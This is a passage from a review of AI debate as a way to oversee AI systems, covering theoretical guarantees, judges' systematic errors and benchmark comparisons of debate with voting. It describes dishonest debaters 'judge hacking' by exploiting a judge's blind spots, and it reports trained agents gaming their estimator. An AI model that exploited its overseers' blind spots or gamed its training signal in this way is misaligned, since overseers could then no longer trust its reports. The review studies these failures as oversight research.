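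Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has estimates that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and that he can produce them with computing power comparable to hers. However, the computation required rises steeply with the number of claims in each split. Their bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The procedure they use to construct Bob also requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would have to find a good estimator in some other way. When Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, the agents ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information.

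An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

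A proof is much less stable, because it needs all of its steps. If a conclusion depends on q claims that must all hold, ρ equals q. Consider a proof of 1,024 lines that the debaters halve ten times. Each split has ρ = 2, and getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 2¹⁰ debates, or about one for every line of the proof, so debate offers little advantage over checking every line.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. It therefore tends to err by rejecting true claims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider safer than accepting false ones. Their guarantee gives debaters an incentive to answer correctly on most questions, but it doesn't promise a correct verdict in every debate.

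The first version of the theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Judges with blind spots

Allowing for random disagreement between people doesn't protect a debate from a judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of the steps it sees, and a correct argument has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of getting at least one step wrong. A dishonest critic who knows the judge's habits can look for that step and object to it, so the judge may reject most correct arguments of this length.

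*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for judges who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that picks out up to that fraction of questions, and he may replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. This is again a problem for proofs, because Bob's rule can pick out one essential step, and Alice then loses unless she has another route to the same conclusion.

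It is also unclear which questions the judge's error rate, ε, should be measured on. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could steer nearly every dispute into that 1%. Irving therefore distinguishes a judge's errors on natural questions from its errors on the questions where debates end, and a low error rate on natural questions doesn't make a debate safe.

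Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for winning a judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise their theoretical argument that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. They argue that a varied jury could reduce this risk, but a larger jury won't help if its members share the same biases. They also argue that a jury should be robust to the worst claims that debaters can steer it towards, not just accurate on average.

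In the 100-step argument, the benefit of adding judges depends on how much their errors overlap. If three judges each err independently on 1% of steps, a majority errs on about 0.03%, and the chance that the argument contains a step the majority would misjudge falls from 63% with one judge to about 3%. If all three misjudge the same steps, the chance stays at 63%. AI judges may be closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries made of copies of one model.

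### What mathematics and code can satisfy

These guarantees apply to a real system only if the debaters play close to their best, the judge is right about small steps, and the argument lets a critic locate an error or at least estimate where it might be.

Near-optimal play is the hardest condition to establish in either field, because it depends on the models rather than the subject. Existing theorems don't show that ordinary training will produce it. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first agent that lies again. A critic that misses a flaw it could have found breaks the guarantee even if it is honest. This concern has some practical support, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers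 from wrong ones.

Mathematics can satisfy the condition on the judge almost completely if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. Little is then left to debate except whether the formal statement means what people intended. Ordinary written proofs are less secure because their steps often rely on phrases such as "it follows easily", and a judge may not know whether the step does follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

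Errors are also easier to locate in a formal proof than in an informal one. If a proof omits a case, the critic can check every line and find nothing wrong. The critic can attack the omission only if the proposer has stated that its list of cases is complete.

Disputes about code can often be narrowed to a fact that anyone can check. In an example from the prover-estimator paper, a reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the live system uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. Tests can also make the case for a program more stable than a proof, because many tests can support the same conclusion without it depending on any single one.

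This works best for claims about what a program does on a particular input. A human may still need to judge whether that behaviour is what the user wanted. A claim that no attacker can break into the program is harder still, because it covers every possible input. One working attack refutes it, and the judge can run that attack to check. But if neither debater can find one, the judge can't tell whether the program is secure or its flaw is too well hidden.

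## Accuracy experiments: exchanging answers against simple voting

Theorems about perfect debaters can't show how real models behave. Most of the evidence on that comes from simple experiments in which models exchange answers to a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and researchers count how many they get right. Early results favoured debate, but much of its advantage disappeared when researchers compared it with better prompting and with voting. Debate has done better on some hard problems and with models trained to debate.

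### The first results

Du and colleagues tested three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model from March 2023. The test questions were 100 arithmetic expressions, such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, and 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
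| Vote of three agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate between three agents | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate's lead over voting in arithmetic is too large to be explained by chance. On GSM8K the lead is four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. Each debater also wrote at least two answers, while each voter wrote one. Still, Du and colleagues found cases in which all three agents started wrong and ended right. Voting can't do that, because it can only pick an answer that an agent has already given.

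Du and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, accuracy rose from 63.9% for a single answer to 71.1% after debate. They didn't compare debate with a vote because they thought the answers in their factual tests were too hard to match up. That is true of the short biographies they also asked for, but on MMLU each agent picks a letter, so the answers could easily have been counted. The result therefore doesn't show whether debate would have beaten a vote.

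### Retests against better baselines

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The debates made about six model calls per question. The main baseline made one call, with the added instruction "Let's think step by step". The table shows how many of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark had each debate method doing significantly better or worse than that baseline.

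| Debate method | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues' method | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Multi-Persona (two opponents and a judge agent) | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Exchange-of-Thought (three roles, with confidence ratings) | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| ChatEval (fixed roles, then a vote) | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse (changing roles and a judge agent) | 5 | 14 | 17 |

No method beat the baseline in more than 14% of the combinations. Each result rests on three runs, so small differences could go unnoticed in the middle column.

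The comparison is a little unfair to Du and colleagues' method, because its agents were not told to think step by step. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it just answered the question, 74.7% after debate, and 80.7% when it worked alone with that instruction. Debate helped, but adding the five-word instruction helped more and used about a sixth of the calls. The instruction also improved the debates. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat plain prompting in 34 of 45 comparisons, which explains how earlier papers could honestly report gains.

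Du and colleagues' method did better in mathematics than on general knowledge. It won two of the eight mathematics combinations and lost two, but won only two of the 20 knowledge combinations and lost ten. With GPT-4o-mini, debate scored higher than a vote on MATH, a set of competition problems (75.4% to 74.0%), but lower on GSM8K (94.9% to 95.7%) and MMLU (74.7% to 82.1%).

Programming tests have no voting baseline, because two correct programs can look completely different. AgentVerse scored 85.6% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 78.1% for one step-by-step answer. But AgentVerse also runs the programs and shows the agents the results. Du and colleagues' method, which doesn't do this, scored 68.1%. Running the programs probably accounts for most of AgentVerse's improvement.

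Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about mixing models. They had each agent choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B every time it wrote something. With Du and colleagues' method, this mixed debate averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks. When the two models worked alone, step by step, their average was 72.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's was 77.0%, so anyone with access to both models could just use GPT-4o-mini.

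### How the group chooses its answer

The rule for choosing a final answer can matter as much as the discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting and consensus rules using groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. Voting averaged 13.2 points higher on three reasoning tasks, and consensus averaged 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests. They recommend choosing the rule based on the type of task.

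These results are weak support for using votes in technical reasoning. None of the three reasoning tasks is mathematical, and nearly all of the gain comes from two of them. Voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 points on a reading test, but by only 0.2 points on yes-or-no questions that take several steps. On the reading test, consensus did better when the passage didn't contain the answer, so part of voting's effect may have been to change how willing the agents were to say that there was no answer.

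The rules also changed how long the agents talked. Voting groups had to discuss the question for three rounds before they could vote, while consensus groups stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. Every vote came after a discussion, so the experiment doesn't compare debate with independent voting. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading anyone else's, and by up to 7.4% under a procedure that limited how much the agents communicated, which hints that independence helps.

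### Seven tasks, with and without debate

Choi and colleagues compared debate directly with voting. They tested nine versions of debate among five agents, varying the number of rounds (two, three or five) and whether agents saw everyone's answers, only a few neighbours' answers, or a central agent's summary. The table compares the best version for each task with a vote on the five initial answers.

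| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B: vote | Qwen 2.5 7B: best debate | Llama 3.1 8B: vote | Llama 3.1 8B: best debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| Common-sense questions | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 80.3% | 81.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
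| Predicting which reply people prefer | 48.7% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 54.0% |

Picking the best of nine versions of debate after seeing the scores favors debate, which also used several times as many answers as voting. Voting still scored higher on both mathematics tests with both models. Of the other five tasks, debate scored higher on all five with Qwen and on two with Llama, mostly by one to three points. Differences that small could come from picking the best of nine versions.

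Averaged over all seven tasks, voting beat the best single version of debate by 76.9% to 73.8% with Qwen and by 72.4% to 69.9% with Llama. Voting's lead with Qwen disappears without the arithmetic task, where the same version of debate averages 73.4% on the remaining six and voting 73.2%. On this evidence, voting is the safer choice, but it isn't much better on every task.

Choi and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B. On GSM8K, voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, and on choosing how a passage continues they tied at 86.7%. A single answer from this model scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the 7B model, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

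Debate became more accurate when Choi and colleagues made it more like a vote. In one variant, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both variants raised Qwen's average accuracy to around 76%, slightly below its average from voting on the initial answers without debate.

### What the extra computing buys

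Evaluations have since spread to more kinds of question. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, evaluates debate across subject domains and types of input, such as text and images. But testing debate more widely doesn't settle whether the same computing would have helped more if used for something other than debate.

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with solitary revision. In both, ten copies of a model answer a question, revise their answers twice and then vote. In debate, each copy also reads the other nine answers before revising. The questions come from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school math problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which contains the MMLU questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

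| Test and model | Debate | Solitary revision | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, solitary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
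| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than voting in all six rows and used two to three times as many tokens, though Llama's gaps are small enough to be chance. Almost all of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's output was about the same length with either method, but its input was five times as long with debate.

In a third condition, agents received solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard this way, significantly more than with relevant solutions. This result counts against the idea that agents gain from each other's reasoning. However, the unrelated solutions were coherent mathematics, so they may have prompted agents to use helpful methods or the right format.

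However, the debaters were at a serious disadvantage because they saw only about 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each peer's reasoning, which is often too little to check a calculation. Longer extracts might have helped, but debate would then have required even more computation.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) reports the best result for debate at roughly equal compute. It compares a debate among three Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with different personas to a vote on five attempts by one agent.

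| Test | Debate | Vote | Tokens, debate | Tokens, vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 81.9% | 77.3% | 4,034 | 3,482 |
| MMLU | 89.5% | 88.2% | 3,348 | 3,772 |
| GSM8K | 76.4% | 74.5% | 3,446 | 3,622 |

Debate was also more accurate than voting on three sets of questions about images, and it used fewer tokens. These results would be strong evidence for debate if the comparison was fair, but it may have put voting at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues' default setting removes the randomness from the model's choice of words. If the vote also used this setting, its five attempts would have been nearly identical and had little chance of correcting each other. The debaters would still have differed because they had different instructions.

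The mathematics score is also suspiciously low. Gemini scored 71.3% on GSM8K with one step-by-step answer per question, while the older GPT-4o-mini scored 93.6% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A limit of 512 tokens per response may have cut solutions short. If so, some of the "corrections" in debate may just be agents finishing solutions that had been cut off.

More debate didn't help in this setup. A larger scheme with five agents in subgroups used 15,321 tokens per GSM8K problem and scored 73.4%, lower than simple voting.

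### Debating only some questions

Fan and colleagues' main proposal is to skip most debates. In their system, iMAD, one agent answers the question, argues against its own answer and rates its confidence in each side. A small classifier then checks 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, and starts a debate if the answer looks doubtful. They trained the classifier on biomedical and image questions from two datasets that they didn't use for testing.

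The GSM8K results show why debating only selected questions can work. Debating every question corrected 19.1% of the answers but turned 14.0% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.1 points. The classifier sent only about 22% of the questions to debate, which kept 16.2 of the 19.1 points of corrections and avoided 11.3 of the 14.0 points of losses. Selective debate reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for debating every question, and used less than a third of the tokens.

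The benefit was smaller on factual questions. On the medical exam, selective debate scored 82.0%, almost the same as constant debate. On MMLU, the classifier found only half of the errors that debate could fix, and selective debate scored 89.2%, slightly below constant debate's 89.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and confident, which makes them hard for the classifier to detect. Selective debate still cut token use by more than two thirds.

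A simpler system that started a debate whenever the model's stated confidence fell below 0.8 scored only 72.6% on GSM8K, because the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so those answers were not debated.

Selective debate looks like one of the more promising uses of debate because it puts fewer right answers at risk. But the experiment didn't compare it with selective voting. If the classifier is good at finding doubtful answers, voting on a few more independent attempts at those questions might work just as well.

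### Changing what the agents read

Even the order of the answers affects a debate. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the correct solutions to the end of the list that each agent read. With Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy rose by 22.8 points on both logical deduction and geometry puzzles, which suggests that the agents weren't judging solutions only on their merits.

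The practical version of the method puts the most popular answer last, because putting the right answer last would require already knowing it. This raised accuracy by 8.8 points for the same model on logical deduction and by 2.0 points for GPT-4o-mini. Like Choi and colleagues' variants, it improves debate by increasing the majority's influence.

Zhu and colleagues changed the content instead, using varied starting answers and confidence ratings. They also trained the agents to use each other's ratings. GPQA, in the table below, is a set of difficult science questions that they kept out of training.

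| Test and model | Vote | Plain debate | Varied start | Varied start and trained confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| GPQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
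| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

The full method beat the vote in all 16 of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The varied start alone beat the vote in 11 of them. In the table, the full method gained about two points in mathematics, almost nothing on MMLU, and the most on GPQA.

The vote had two disadvantages, however. It used five answers, while the full method drew ten and then ran further rounds with five agents. It also used the original models, while the debaters had extra training that rewarded right answers. A vote among the trained models would have shown how much of the gain came from the debate.

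Zhu and colleagues tested whether the confidence ratings mattered by training other agents to combine answers without them. With a varied start, those agents scored 89.3% on GSM8K with Qwen and 89.1% with Llama, so the ratings added about four points for Qwen and nothing for Llama. On GPQA, the ratings added less than a point for either model, which suggests that most of the gain there came from learning to choose between conflicting answers.

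### Training agents to compare solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models to solve a mathematics problem again after reading earlier solutions. The model first writes eight solutions. In the more successful version of the method, the training program then shows it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order, and the model writes several new solutions. Training rewards right answers at both stages, so the model can't do well by always following the majority or always picking the solution it reads first.

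The baseline was ordinary training, which rewards only the solutions a model writes alone. Five copies of Qwen3 8B then solved competition problems and exchanged answers once. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Test | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
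| MATH500 | 86.6% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 79.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 32.2% |
| Average | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate was slightly worse than a vote after ordinary training, but 4.9 points better after debate training. Two smaller models, with 4 billion and 3 billion parameters, gained 3.5 and 1.7 points over their own votes. This is the clearest evidence that agents can learn to use each other's solutions. It also avoids the problem with Zhu and colleagues' comparison, because the trained model took part in both the vote and the debate. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain in the 2025 row is about two problems, averaged over five runs.

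The vote in the table uses five answers and the debate uses ten. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested a larger vote with the same trained Qwen3 8B, using 32 attempts per problem (four on MATH500). It averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate, and the larger vote also scored higher with the two smaller models. This comparison is also unequal, since 32 attempts are many more than ten. A ten-answer vote would probably score between 56.7% and 65.0%, which could be higher or lower than the debate.

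On the AMC and AIME problems, accuracy rose at first with extra rounds of debate, then fell. Debate training also made the models better at working alone. The average accuracy of a single Qwen3 8B answer rose from 52.7% to 56.3%, so the training might be worthwhile even for models that won't be used in debates.

### Difficult questions and ageing tests

How much debate helps seems to depend less on a question's subject than on how often the model already gets it right. Zhu and colleagues looked at 62 sets of questions, including the 57 MMLU subjects, and found that debate tended to gain more where the model's accuracy was lower. With both of their models, plain debate beat voting on GPQA and formal logic, the two tests with the lowest scores, and lost to it on GSM8K.

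The break-even rule predicts this pattern, but low accuracy alone doesn't make debate better than voting. With ordinary training, Qwen3 4B scored 3.8 points lower on MATH500 when it debated instead of voting, but 3.0 points higher on AMC 2023 and 1.6 points higher on AIME 2024. The 8B model, trained the same way, scored more than a point lower with debate on each of those two harder tests.

Some of these benchmarks are no longer very useful for measuring error correction. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.7% on GSM8K with simple voting in early 2025, which left about four points for any method to gain. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99% on arithmetic. Leading models now solve nearly everything in GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and have little room to improve on MMLU and GPQA.

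The models in these experiments are also old. Du and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 all came out in the second half of 2024, and Qwen3 in the first half of 2025. Most of the tested models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people now use for serious technical work.

It's hard to say which way this biases the results. A stronger model starts with more right answers that debate could turn wrong, but it may also be better at spotting flaws in a peer's solution, a skill that Liu, Chen and colleagues had to train into their models. Testing this would require problems that current models still often get wrong, and a comparison between debate and a vote with the same token budget.

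## Transcript studies: how correct answers are lost

Records of each agent's answer after every round show that agents often give up correct answers and that different models make many of the same mistakes before the debate begins, but the causes are harder to establish.

### Strong and weak models in one group

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates between three models of very different ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 93.2% of a sample of GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.4% and Mistral 7B solved 34.2%. Wynn and colleagues formed all ten possible groups of three agents from these models. The agents answered, read each other's responses and revised twice. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each result averages five runs of 100 questions. The table compares a vote on the first answers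 with a vote after the debate.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
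| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA but only four of the ten on GSM8K. On average, it fell 3.4 points on each of the multiple-choice tests and rose 0.3 points on GSM8K. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. The results are fairly good evidence that debate makes answers about general knowledge less accurate, but much weaker evidence that it does so in mathematics.

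Weak partners could still do harm in mathematics. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, so at least 6.8% of the group's answers went from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini with two Llama agents gained 4.4 points, but the group only reached about the same score as GPT-4o-mini alone. Mixed groups that included GPT-4o-mini scored lower than it did alone in 14 of 15 results, though some only narrowly.

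Wynn and colleagues also tracked how individual answers changed. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The pattern continued in the second round, when some agents that had kept a right answer through the first round gave it up. This is a reason to doubt that longer debates would fix the problem.

How often agents lose right answers depends heavily on the model. Li, Liu and Yuen found that groups of GLM-4.6 agents lost 3.9% of the answers they had right at the start. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that peers' solutions unsettled previously correct reasoning at rates of up to 70% in groups of ten small models. The two figures measure different things, and the second is the worst case, but they are too far apart for any single rate to describe debate in general.

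Groups also lose correct answers at the final vote. In *The Cost of Consensus*, accuracy would have been up to 32.3 points higher if a group were counted as correct whenever any of its agents produced the right answer. No group could recover all of these answers without already knowing which were right, but the gap shows how often a group can produce a correct answer and then reject it.

### Disagreement and instability

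*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* separates the uncertainty in a mathematics debate into two parts. Discussion tends to reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is disagreement between the agents, but it can increase aleatoric uncertainty, which is each agent's inconsistency with itself.

To measure them, the experimenters ask each agent the same question many times at the same point in the debate and record how often it gives each answer. They then calculate the entropy of those answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is 0 if the agent always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it divides its answers equally between two. For the group,

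entropy of all answers pooled = disagreement + average entropy of each agent.

Disagreement is whatever remains after subtracting the agents' own inconsistency from the total. Suppose two agents choose between the answers 12 and 15:

| | Agent 1 says 12 | Agent 2 says 12 | Total | Disagreement | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before debate | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
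| After debate | 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

Before the debate, each agent is fairly confident, but they disagree. Afterwards they agree, but both are close to guessing. If 12 is right, their average accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%. If 15 is right, it has fallen to 40%. The uncertainty figures are the same in both cases because neither measure depends on which answer is correct.

The experiments paired seven models in various ways for five rounds on competition mathematics. Disagreement generally fell over the debates, whether or not the agents were converging on the right answer. Instability stayed low or fell in successful debates but stayed high or rose in failed ones, which suggests that some agents lose right answers because a peer's solution confuses them. This is only a correlation, however, since a model given problems that are too hard for it will tend to be both inconsistent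 and wrong, with or without a debate.

Mixing models worked better here than it did for Wynn and colleagues. When Qwen 2.5 3B debated the stronger Qwen3 4B, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 38.8% to 54.8% over the five rounds. When it debated a copy of itself, the accuracy of one copy rose only from 36.9% to 39.8%. On GSM8K, the weaker model improved from 82.8% to 87.3%, while the stronger one barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.5%. Debate corrected some of the weaker model's errors, but anyone who could run both models would still have done better on GSM8K by asking the stronger one alone than by using the weaker one's final answers.

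Some pairings of Llama with Qwen models failed because the agents' instability offset the benefit of having much to disagree about. Weaker models also switched between right and wrong answers more often than stronger ones. A good pairing therefore seems to need a strong model that keeps its right answers and a weaker one that can follow its explanations. The paper also proves that a message from a different model is more useful than one from another copy of the same model if it carries more new information, but this is nearly true by definition.

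### Confidence and sound reasoning

If agents lose right answers by trusting bad arguments, a system could try to give less weight to arguments written with low confidence, measured, for example, by the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. There is some reason for caution, because accuracy and token-level uncertainty rose together in one of the mathematics debates.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of confidence in debates about how to score student essays. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a score, a second looked for flaws in the argument, and GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning of both. The correlation between confidence and grades averaged 0.335 for the first agent and 0.177 for the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

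Confidence was a better indicator of serious failures, such as invented evidence. Between a response with such a failure and one without, confidence would rank the two correctly 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Keramati and colleagues tried several ways of measuring confidence and reported the strongest result for each.

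This evidence suggests that confidence is least informative for the critic, whose objections a group most needs to be able to weigh. But the experiment compares confidence with another model's opinion of an argument about an essay. Keramati and colleagues plan to extend it to mathematics, where they could compare confidence with correct answers and might find a different relationship.

### When models make the same mistake

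Agents can also fail without influencing each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the wrong answers of 349 models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

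Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using models from several companies is therefore a limited safeguard, and may become weaker as models improve.

Some of this agreement would occur without any shared training. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, so two people who had never met would also match more than a third of the time. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share an error. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that a measure of agreement between models fell from 0.498 to about zero after adjusting for question difficulty. This is a single study from a small research outfit, but it is a good reason not to attribute the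 whole 60% to shared training.

When a group has to choose an answer, how often its agents' wrong answers match matters more than why they match. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time and fail independently. Out of 100 questions, they are on average both right on 49 and both wrong on 9. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, they agree on a wrong answer 3 times, so about 6% of their agreements are wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, that rises to 5.4 times, or about 10% of their agreements.

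The damage is greater when agents also fail on the same questions. Suppose all the agents make the same mistakes on 20 of 100 questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the other 80. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall.

| | Independent errors | Shared trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 3 is right | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Majority of 15 is right | 95.0% | 80.0% |
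| At least one of 3 starts with the right answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Answer is right when all 3 agree | at least 93% | 73% |

The trap barely affects a vote of three, but it keeps larger votes from ever exceeding 80% accuracy. The fourth row, which assumes that agents always recognise a correct solution, matters most for debate. Such agents would reach 97.3% with independent errors, because at least one agent nearly always has a correct solution. With the shared trap, they would reach only 79.8% unless discussion produced a correct answer that no agent had at the start. A critic that has made the same mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader accepted errors that it had made too.

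*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors limit voting. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would have reached 95%.

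There is less evidence of this kind about mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* examines 45 attempts by three models at 15 competition problems. Eight of the 11 errors came from solutions that hit a length limit. In two others, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. A debate would struggle to catch errors like these, but two cases can't show how common they are.

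### Reviewers that grow closer together

Conference reviewing is a more realistic test, because reviewers must find weaknesses in long technical documents. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. They compared the results with the human reviews, author replies, reviewer discussions and final decisions.

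Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but eight models combined were only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. The eight pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

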